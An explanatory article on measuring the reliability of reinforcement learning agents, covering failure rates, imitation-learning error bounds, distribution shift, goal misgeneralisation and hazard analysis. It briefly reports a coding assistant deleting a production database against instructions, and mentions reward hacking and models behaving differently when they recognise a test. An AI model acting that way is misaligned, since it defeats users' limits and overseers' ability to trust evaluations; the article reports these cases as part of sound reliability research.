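# Assessing the reliability of reinforcement learning agents in deployed systems

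## What a reinforcement learning agent is and what reliability means for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores over time. Engineers use the method when the outcome depends on a sequence of decisions and the right decision for every situation is hard to write down. Typical uses include controlling robots and industrial equipment, and developers now also train language models this way to carry out tasks on a computer.

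Some of these agents control dangerous equipment. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that the automation company Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that a group of them runs acid gas removal, a stage in purifying natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to its production control system to use the plant's existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Anyone who has to approve such a system wants to know how often it will fail in use. Answering that requires terms from both machine learning and safety engineering, and the two fields use some of the same terms differently.

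### The agent loop and its notation

A reinforcement learning agent might steer a delivery robot across a factory yard from a loading dock to a warehouse door. Several times a second, the agent reads the robot's sensors (the observation) and sets its wheel speeds (the action). The robot moves, a forklift comes nearer, and the sensors give a new reading. During training, the agent also receives a reward, a number whose total it learns to increase.

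Everything outside the agent is its environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts as environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and sensing hardware. A slipping wheel is therefore part of the environment, and any failure rate describes the agent together with its hardware and the place where it operates.

The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything from the past that matters for the future. A single laser scan is not enough, because it shows a forklift four metres away but not whether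 the forklift is approaching. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general model for such cases, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent gets a noisy or incomplete view of the state and has to estimate it from what it has observed so far.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example considers only the one forklift lane in the middle of the yard. The lane is busy one time in five when the robot reaches it, and otherwise clear. The robot can go or wait.

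| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | go | arrived | 1 | +10 |
| busy | wait | clear | 1/3 | −1 |
| busy | wait | busy | 2/3 | −1 |
| busy | go | arrived | 0.95 | +10 |
| busy | go | crashed | 0.05 | −50 |

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a real robot it is usually a neural network. This example needs only two policies, "always go" and "wait for clear", under which the robot goes only when the lane is clear.

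An episode is one complete run from a starting condition to an end, in this case one crossing. The record of its states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. Its probability is the chance of the starting state multiplied, step by step, by the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the environment responds as it did:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

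Suppose the robot follows "wait for clear", finds the lane busy, waits twice and then goes. That trajectory has probability 0.2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 4.4%.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the trajectory above has a return of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy can produce.

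### Three forms in deployment

A frozen policy, which no longer learns once it is in use, is the simplest form to assess. In a recent example, *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful demonstration in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller for pointing manoeuvres. Such controllers keep a spacecraft from tumbling and aim its cameras and antennas (University of Würzburg). The developers trained this one entirely in simulation and then ran it on InnoCube, a small satellite. Because a frozen policy does not change, earlier trials test the same decision rule that is used in operation. However, the policy's surroundings can still change (distribution shift), so the trial results can become less relevant.

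Other policies keep learning after release. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe Tab, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accepted. In practice this kind of learning produces a series of frozen policies, each used only briefly, which makes them hard to assess. If the yard robot worked around the clock, made 200 crossings a day and received a new policy every five hours, each version would make about 42 crossings. A version that crashed on average once in a hundred crossings would have about a two-in-three chance of being replaced before it crashed. Trials of one version are also weak evidence about the next unless somebody can show that the update changed nothing important.

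A language model trained with reinforcement learning can also act through software tools. The state is then roughly the conversation so far plus the condition of the files and programs the model can reach, and an action may be a sentence or a command. Murphy treats a conversation with a chatbot as an episode whose length depends on both the model's choices and the user's replies. Cursor's coding agent Composer, for example, reads files and runs terminal commands, and it also keeps learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours, each checked against a set of tests before release. They find the user, who is part of the environment for this kind of agent, much harder to simulate than the computer.

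Failures can do serious damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### Failure, reliability, safety, availability and robustness

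Safety engineers had defined most of these terms before learned controllers became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. This includes cases where a system violates its specification and cases where it meets a specification that described the job badly. For the robot, a collision is a failure. If the operator needs the parcel, a crossing that never reaches the door is also a failure.

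Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US risk framework now under revision, takes this definition from an international standard. The glossary entry *Reliability* from the European Union Agency for Railways allows time to be measured in units of use, such as cycles or kilometres, so an assessor can count crossings instead of hours. If each crossing fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ crossings in a row without failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 crossings, that chance is about 37% when $p$ = 0.01 and 90% when $p$ = 0.001.

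Availability is a system's readiness to provide correct service. A robot that halts in one crossing out of ten but restarts within seconds is almost always available, but it is not very reliable. If a robot never fails while moving but spends every second day in the workshop, it is reliable with an availability of about 50%.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can be reliable without being safe, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the specification asks for delivery within three minutes. If the robot manages this in 999 crossings out of 1,000 by driving fast along the pedestrian walkway, it is reliable but unsafe. If it instead stops whenever anything comes within five metres and reaches the door in only six crossings out of ten, it is unreliable, but still safe as long as stopping in the yard endangers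 nobody. Dong, Zhao and Huang's *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* gives the extreme case of a vehicle that drives in circles forever, which is safe but useless.

The surroundings alone can change the consequences of the same behavior. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, the "always go" policy behaves the same way whether an empty pallet truck or a person is in the lane, and only the consequences differ.

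Robustness is the least settled of the five terms. NIST quotes a definition of it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and researchers measure this in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under altered conditions by the success rate under normal ones and cap the result at 1. A robot that arrives in 96% of dry crossings and 72% of wet ones scores 0.75. Dong and colleagues measure how often a robot that has come close to crashing still finishes its mission. The same robot would score 0.9 on this measure if it came dangerously near an obstacle in 40 of 500 crossings and completed 36 of those 40 without a crash.

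"Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Rabanser and colleagues use it to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. This is much broader than the standard definition, so a "reliability score" for a language-model agent need not be a probability.

### Why average return is not a measure of reliability

Developers usually report an agent's performance as its average return. In the forklift lane example, "always go" crashes in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of crossings and arrives in the rest, so its expected return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4. "Wait for clear" always arrives, but it waits three steps on average in the fifth of crossings when the lane is busy, so its expected return is also 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 9.4.

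The two policies have identical averages, but at 200 crossings a day, one hits a forklift about twice a day and the other never does. A short demonstration could even make the policy that crashes look better, because "always go" has an 82% chance of getting through 20 crossings without a crash, and it would then show a perfect average of 10.

The tie depends on the penalty of 50. Lower it to 40 and "always go" scores 9.5, so training would prefer the policy that crashes; raise it to 60 and the score drops to 9.3. What the reward does is put a price on a crash, measured here in steps of waiting, and a policy that saves enough time can afford to pay it. A safety requirement normally limits how often crashes happen, whatever time they save. (Training can also find ways to raise the reward that its designers never intended, known as reward hacking.)

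Discounting can widen the gap. Murphy notes that $\gamma$ = 0.95, at ten steps a second, corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. The 50-point penalty for a crash six seconds away is then multiplied by 0.95⁶⁰, which reduces it to about 2.3 points, even though the crash does the same damage to the forklift.

In symbols, let $F$ be the set of trajectories that contain a failure. The failure probability is

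$$p_F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_F(\tau)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_F(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains a failure and 0 if it does not. Expected return averages a different quantity over the same trajectories, so in general neither number determines the other. There is an exception. If the reward is −1 for an episode that fails and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the average return is simply the failure rate with a minus sign. But if only crashes count as failures, a robot that never leaves the dock earns the best possible score, so developers add rewards for progress and the two quantities separate again.

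An experiment by Dong and colleagues gives some support for this. They trained a navigation policy for a small wheeled robot with a standard algorithm and tracked its safety, robustness and other properties over the first 300 training episodes. They concluded that ordinary training does not improve these properties and that developers need objectives aimed at them directly. One algorithm on one kind of task is weak evidence for a general rule, but the lane arithmetic gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

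When success rate replaces return, an agent can no longer make up for crashes by saving time. But as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike. They keep safety out of their overall score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

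### Terms for stating a claim about reliability

A failure rate means little without the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the robot, it might be a paved yard, free of ice, with at most three forklifts moving.

The operational profile gives the probability of each condition and task in real use. For example, 70% of crossings might take place in dry daylight, 20% in rain and 10% at dusk.

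The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a randomly drawn demand, here one crossing, ends in a defined failure. If the robot fails in 0.1% of dry crossings, 0.4% of wet ones and 2% of those at dusk, the probability under the profile is 0.0007 + 0.0008 + 0.002 = 0.0035, or about one crossing in 286. If the proportions change to 40%, 30% and 30% in winter, the probability rises to 0.0076, so the same frozen policy fails more than twice as often while still inside its operational design domain.

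An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-stage method for building such arguments for reinforcement learning. Its worked example is also a delivery vehicle. The vehicle's requirements include a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching the goal before its energy runs out, and a limit of 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.

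## Why a held-out test set does not measure an agent that acts

Machine learning developers usually estimate a model's failure rate with a held-out test set. They set aside some labelled examples before training, run the finished model on them and report the share it gets right. This often gives a fair estimate of a spam filter's accuracy in use, but for an agent such as the yard robot, the estimated error rate can be off by a factor of several hundred, even when the test is carried out correctly.

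### What a test score assumes

Suppose an operator drives the robot across the yard by remote control 50 times. A log records the sensor readings and the operator's action at 10,000 moments. A developer runs a policy on each set of readings and counts how often it picks the same action as the operator. The actions match in 9,990 cases, an error rate of 0.1%. Using that rate to predict how often the policy will err when it drives the robot itself requires three assumptions.

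One assumption behind a held-out test set is that the cases are independent, so a mistake on one does not affect the others. In a real crossing, a steering error at step 40 moves the robot, and every later observation comes from the new position. Neighbouring moments in the log are also nearly identical, so 10,000 of them from 50 crossings provide far less information than 10,000 independent cases.

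The test also assumes one fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up about as often in the test set as in use. The log holds the situations the operator got into. A policy in charge of the robot gets into its own, and if the operator never scraped along the fence, the log has nothing on how to get away from it. (A language model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.)

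Finally, a held-out test set needs a right answer for each case. If the operator passed a parked forklift on the left, the test counts passing on the right as an error, though it may have been just as good. The test also counts a harmless wobble and a turn into the forklift equally, as one error each.

Researchers on self-driving cars call this kind of scoring open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, and its actions determine what it meets next. Two surveys, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), accept open-loop scores only as supporting evidence, because open-loop tests don't measure how errors accumulate, how other road users react or whether the policy can recover.

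### The state distribution of a policy

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the notation for this problem. Let $d_\pi^t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions. The state distribution of the policy is the average over an episode of $T$ steps:

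$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t(s)$$

Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the chance that the policy errs in state $s$, and let $\pi_0$ be whoever produced the log. The test set then estimates the left-hand quantity below, while the error rate in use is the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_0}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

The policy is the same in both, and only the weight on each state differs.

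In a two-state example, an agent runs for 1,000 steps and is either on course or off course. At each on-course step, it has a 0.1% chance of making an error that takes it off course. The operator who made the log was always on course, so the agent scores 99.9% on the test.

Suppose the agent never recovers. It is still on course at step $t$ with probability $0.999^{t-1}$, and the average over the run is

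$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{1000} 0.999^{t-1} = \frac{1-0.999^{1000}}{1000\times 0.001} \approx 0.63$$

It therefore spends about 37% of its time off course, or 368 steps.

Now suppose the agent gets back on course with probability 0.9 at each off-course step. The share of time off course, $q$, settles at the value where returns balance departures: $0.9q = 0.001(1-q)$. This gives $q \approx 0.0011$, so the agent is off course about 0.1% of the time, or roughly one step per run.

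Both agents have the same test score because they differ only in states that the test set does not contain. A million more on-course cases would allow us to estimate the 0.1% very precisely, but the recovery rate would still be unknown.

The comparison also depends on how failure is defined. Both agents leave the course at least once in 63% of runs, so they are equally dangerous if the course runs along the edge of a loading dock and one departure means a fall. If failure means ending the run off course, the probability is 63% for one agent and 0.1% for the other.

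### How fast errors add up

The two-state agent is a special case of a general bound from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and colleagues take the bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains the idea behind it.

Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $K(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode. The expert $\pi^*$ always picks the same action in the same state. On the expert's own states, the learner errs at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, and the average of these rates is $\epsilon$. Until its first error the learner has followed the expert's path, so the chance that the first error falls at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the worst that can happen is a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Adding up over all steps gives

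$$K(\pi)-K(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the total error grows with the square of the run's length. The agent that never recovers behaves like this at first. It spends about 5 steps off course in a 100-step run and 368 in a 1,000-step run, which is about 75 times as many for a run ten times as long.

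The excess loss grows linearly with $T$ when mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The excess loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$. The agent that recovers is off course for about 1.1 steps per run, which fits this bound well, since it makes about one error per run and each error adds about 1/0.9 = 1.1 steps.

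But $\epsilon$ has a different meaning in the linear bound. It is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, which an operator's log does not supply. For the agent that never recovers, that rate is about 37%, since every off-course step is an error. DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, collects data on these states. It runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data and repeats. An assessor can test a robot in a similar way, by letting it drive and having the operator judge its actions in the states it reaches.

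Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that long tasks carry such a penalty. Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning, in which a model simply learns to predict the expert's actions. Their analysis compares whole trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in an episode. With a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whichever of them is in charge, because their paths are identical up to the first disagreement. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $R\rho$. With $n$ demonstrations, a standard training loss and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they show that the shortfall is at most

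$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The length of the task does not appear. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. In a task of closing brackets in the right order they did, and the researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated expert.

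The result requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly, that the set of candidate policies does not grow with the length of the task (as when one network serves every step), and that the total reward stays in a fixed range. It also concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs, not what a per-step test score means. In the two-state example, $\rho$ is 63% for both agents. This is a valid limit on how much more often either agent fails than the expert, but it is too loose to distinguish the two agents.

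Later work narrows the result further by showing that the dependence on length returns when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to remove much of this dependence in the worst case.

When actions are continuous, counting disagreements with the expert is useless, because a learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the ratio of the error in operation to the error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves, if both the expert and the imitator are smooth and deterministic. Committing to several actions at a time,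 using more complex random policies or collecting more varied demonstrations can avoid the problem. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids it in every case.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who is sometimes wrong. If a fraction $\eta$ of the demonstrator's actions comes from noise, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to match the noise-free expert grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, that factor is about 2.7 when $\eta$ is 0.1% and about 23,000 when $\eta$ is 1%. If the learner can ask about the states its own actions lead to, the number needed grows only polynomially.

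The square law describes the worst case. Some tasks do better, but an assessor of a physical robot can rarely confirm that the conditions for this hold. The motor controller that runs beneath the policy also affects the risk of failure. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) shows that the bound on failure depends on the test error multiplied by an amplification factor, which the controller's settings determine. Two robots with the same test error can therefore have different failure bounds.

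Unlike these imitators, an agent trained by reinforcement learning practises in states that its own actions produce, so it has had some chance to learn how to recover from its mistakes. Scoring it on a log of someone else's actions still doesn't test whether it can.

Language models have a version of the same problem, because the text they have already written is part of their state. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for the way earlier mistakes in a conversation make new ones more likely. Removing older turns from the context let models keep going for longer, though the task did not require those turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found the effect in models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and saw no improvement with size, but the effect disappeared when the models used their thinking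 mode, in which they reason before answering. Testing a model in thinking mode is therefore a poor way to judge how reliable it will be when deployed without it.

### How well offline scores predict real performance

A policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still fail on a real robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of imitation policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. Among the five model lines with the most training data, those with lower test error tended to succeed less often (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). The line with the lowest error of all succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

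Part of this reversal comes from scoring different models over different numbers of future steps. Two models that can be compared fairly had almost equal test errors, 4.98 and 5.11, but succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position. A set of demonstrations cannot contain that failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Once the arm had started, the two models succeeded about equally often, 71% and 73% of the time.

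Cowling also cut the idle moments from the start of the training demonstrations for one model line. Success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the test scores looked slightly worse. These results all come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so the percentages will not carry over to other robots, but the reason the failure was missing from the test set should apply to any test set made only of successful demonstrations.

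In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a better offline score. They ran 281 policies in about 1,700 trials of gripping a network cable and plugging it in with a five-fingered hand. Of 67 offline measures, five reliably predicted successful insertion, but only within one family of policies. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movement was. None predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. The researchers suggest that failures to pick it up begin at first contact, which replayed observations do not reproduce.

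Some evidence suggests that open-loop tests can predict closed-loop performance. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that, within one series of driving models, closed-loop failures in simulation fell steadily along with open-loop loss as the models grew. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results to compare different driving methods. Distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance, but a score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. Even so, the method that ranked third on this score ranked fifth in closed-loop driving because it drove cautiously and was penalized for slowness.

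The results also depend on which moments are scored. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that average error over all moments ranked simulated robot policies backwards when the policies differed in the amount of training data. Scoring only the critical parts of the task picked the best policy in every group.

Offline scores can thus help a developer choose among closely related policies, but they are much weaker evidence for an assessor, who needs a failure probability. With a rank correlation of 0.90, the best policy could fail once in ten episodes or once in ten thousand.

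### Where the shift comes from

The state distribution $d_\pi$ depends on the policy, the starting conditions $p_0$, and the environment's responses $P$. A change in any of these is a distribution shift, and each cause requires different evidence.

In the examples so far, the agent's own actions cause the shift. It begins as soon as the policy replaces the operator, even in an unchanged yard, and running the agent reveals it.

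The environment can also change by itself. Rain changes how the robot brakes, and a new shift pattern changes how many forklifts it meets. In Cowling's experiment, one model line started moving in 2 of 50 attempts under the room's ordinary light and in 16 of 50 under brighter light. The simulation-to-reality gap is also a difference in $P$, since a simulator has its own. Off-policy evaluation can correct for a difference between two policies, but its standard forms assume that $P$ is unchanged.

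People and other systems may also adapt to the agent. When a model's predictions change the thing they predict, researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a traffic app that reports a clear road can cause drivers to fill it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes. For agents, *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the environment's responses and the reward as $P^\pi$ and $r^\pi$ to show that both depend on the policy in use.

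If a wait of more than five steps at the forklift lane counts as a late delivery, the "wait for clear" policy is late in 0.2 × (2/3)⁵ = 2.6% of crossings, with the same lane probabilities as before. After a month, the forklift drivers have learned that the robot always gives way, and they use the lane more freely. If the lane is now busy half the time, the robot is late in 6.6% of crossings. The trial result was correct when the assessor measured it, and the policy has not changed. A trial can reveal this kind of shift only if it lasts long enough for people to change their habits.

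Retraining may not solve the problem. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods retrain repeatedly until the policy suits the environment it has produced. The result is stable, but another policy might have produced a better environment. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such settings, though often undesirable. In the yard, a forecast of 6.6% late deliveries may be accurate every month even if nobody finds that rate acceptable.

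Further learning changes the policy and therefore $d_\pi$, even if the yard and its drivers stay the same. In practice, further learning often combines with adaptation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model influences its environment, the environment produces new data, and developers train the next model on that data.

### When the skill survives and the goal does not

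A shift can also expose a fault the agent already had. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as skilfully as before.

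The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities under the shift but pursues an unintended goal. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Capability failures are easier to notice. A yard robot that can no longer navigate will probably stop or wander, whereas one with the wrong goal drives smoothly to the wrong place.

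Ordinary held-out testing would have missed the fault. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so a developer could have reserved a thousand unseen levels for testing. But the coin would have been at the right end of every one, so an agent that runs to the right would have scored the same as one that looks for coins.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Its training had been consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

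A little variety in training can be enough to stop an agent from relying on an object's usual location. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge the region containing the cheese considerably before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

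*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when an agent is trained for the best average score, but not when training minimises the worst shortfall from the best achievable score. In small grid worlds, agents trained on randomised levels still misgeneralised. Methods based on the worst shortfall were less prone to this, but they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

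These examples are games, so they don't show how often the fault occurs in deployed systems. They do suggest a test in which an assessor lists the features that always occurred together in training and then separates them. For example, if every training run ended at a door with a green lamp above it, the assessor could move the lamp and check whether the agent still goes to the door.

### Performance over time

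Because the state distribution can drift, an average over a whole trial may hide a rising failure rate. Suppose two policies each fail in 1% of crossings over a ten-week trial with the same number of crossings every week. The first fails in 1% of crossings every week, while the second starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week to 1.9%. If the trend continues, the second policy will fail in 2.1% of crossings in week eleven.

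*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with three imaginary agents that all have an average return of 10. One agent's return holds steady, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. The paper proposes two procedures, one for when the tester controls the distribution shift and one for when the tester doesn't.

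A tester can run two copies of the agent with the same random seeds and introduce a change in only one of them, at a chosen moment. In a deterministic simulator, the two copies behave identically up to that moment, so any later difference between them is the effect of the change.

If the tester does not control the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues fit a trend to the results so far and forecast the next 100 episodes with a 99% prediction interval. They chose 99% over the usual 95% because intervals from their trend method tend to be too narrow. A prediction interval gives a range for future results, while the more familiar confidence interval gives a range for the average. Suppose crossing times are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. After 400 crossings, the 99% confidence interval for the average is about 1.3 seconds either way. The 99%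 prediction interval for the next crossing is about 26 seconds either way, and more trials will hardly narrow it. Someone waiting for a parcel needs the prediction interval because they are waiting on a single crossing.

They tried both procedures on Atari games, using small changes to the image that mislead the network. Under constant interference, agents trained with the PPO algorithm generally did as badly as those trained with A2C, or worse. When the interference came and went at random, the PPO agents usually had the higher forecast, though in most games the intervals overlapped. The pattern of the shift can therefore affect which agent looks more robust.

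Another test used five cooperating agents in a power-grid simulation. Replacing one or two of them with equally well-trained agents from another group made little difference to performance, but replacing three caused a sharp drop. A single untrained replacement did more harm than three trained ones.

The comparison with an undisturbed copy needs a deterministic simulator, so it cannot be done in a real yard. The forecasts also predict returns, so they share the weakness of average return as a measure of safety. They are of little use for rare failures, because a long series of crossings without a collision contains no trend to extrapolate.

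The table compares the two kinds of evaluation.

| | Supervised model | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | One labelled case | One complete episode |
| Source of the test cases | A fixed data set | Runs with the policy itself in charge, $d_\pi$ |
| Correct output | One label per case | Any course of action that meets the requirement |
| Reach of an error | That case | Every later state in the episode |
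| Main gap in a held-out test | Cases unlike the test data | Recovery from errors, and failures that no log contains |
| Effect of release on later cases | Often small, unless people react to the predictions | Immediate through the agent's actions, then further as people adapt or the policy learns |
| Result to report | Accuracy on the stated distribution | Probability of failure per episode under a stated operational profile, followed over time |

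## How to set the reliability requirement

A reliability requirement for an agent is expressed as a number, such as one collision in a million crossings. Before choosing the number, the assessor has to identify the harm the system could do, then decide which events count as failures, what counts as one use of the system and how often each kind of use will occur.

### Finding the hazards

Engineers in the chemical industry developed one standard method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a system into parts, called nodes, and combines each node's properties with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". Each combination suggests a way the system could depart from its design. The team then works out the possible causes, the harm that could follow and how to prevent it.

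In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues apply the method to an underwater robot that docks by itself. Combining the guide word "no" with "action" describes a robot that does nothing and drifts off its path in the current. One possible cause is a lost camera signal, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. They also treat the steps of model development as nodes, where "less" means too little data. For the yard robot, "less" might lead the team to notice that the training simulator never contained rain. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the results depend heavily on the team's skill, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable.

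A learned policy can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, covers such cases because it treats accidents as control failures. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of what controls what. They look for unsafe control actions, ask why each might occur and turn the answers into safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the yard robot might fail to brake for a forklift, brake when another vehicle is close behind, brake too late or release the brake too soon.

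The control diagram is hard to draw for a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions, because the network has no separate modules for planning or braking. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-stage process for approving such agents, which includes RL-STPA, an adaptation of STPA. Analysts divide the mission into phases, test the trained policy on each phase and disturb the conditions to see when it fails. They use the failures to change the training or restrict where the system may operate.

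*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated delivery drone that has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles in a forest. The table gives the drone's success rate at getting past an obstacle. The researchers recorded 20 runs for each of the three scenarios they examined in detail: one tree in calm air, three trees in calm air, and one tree in a wind of 9 m/s.

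| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |

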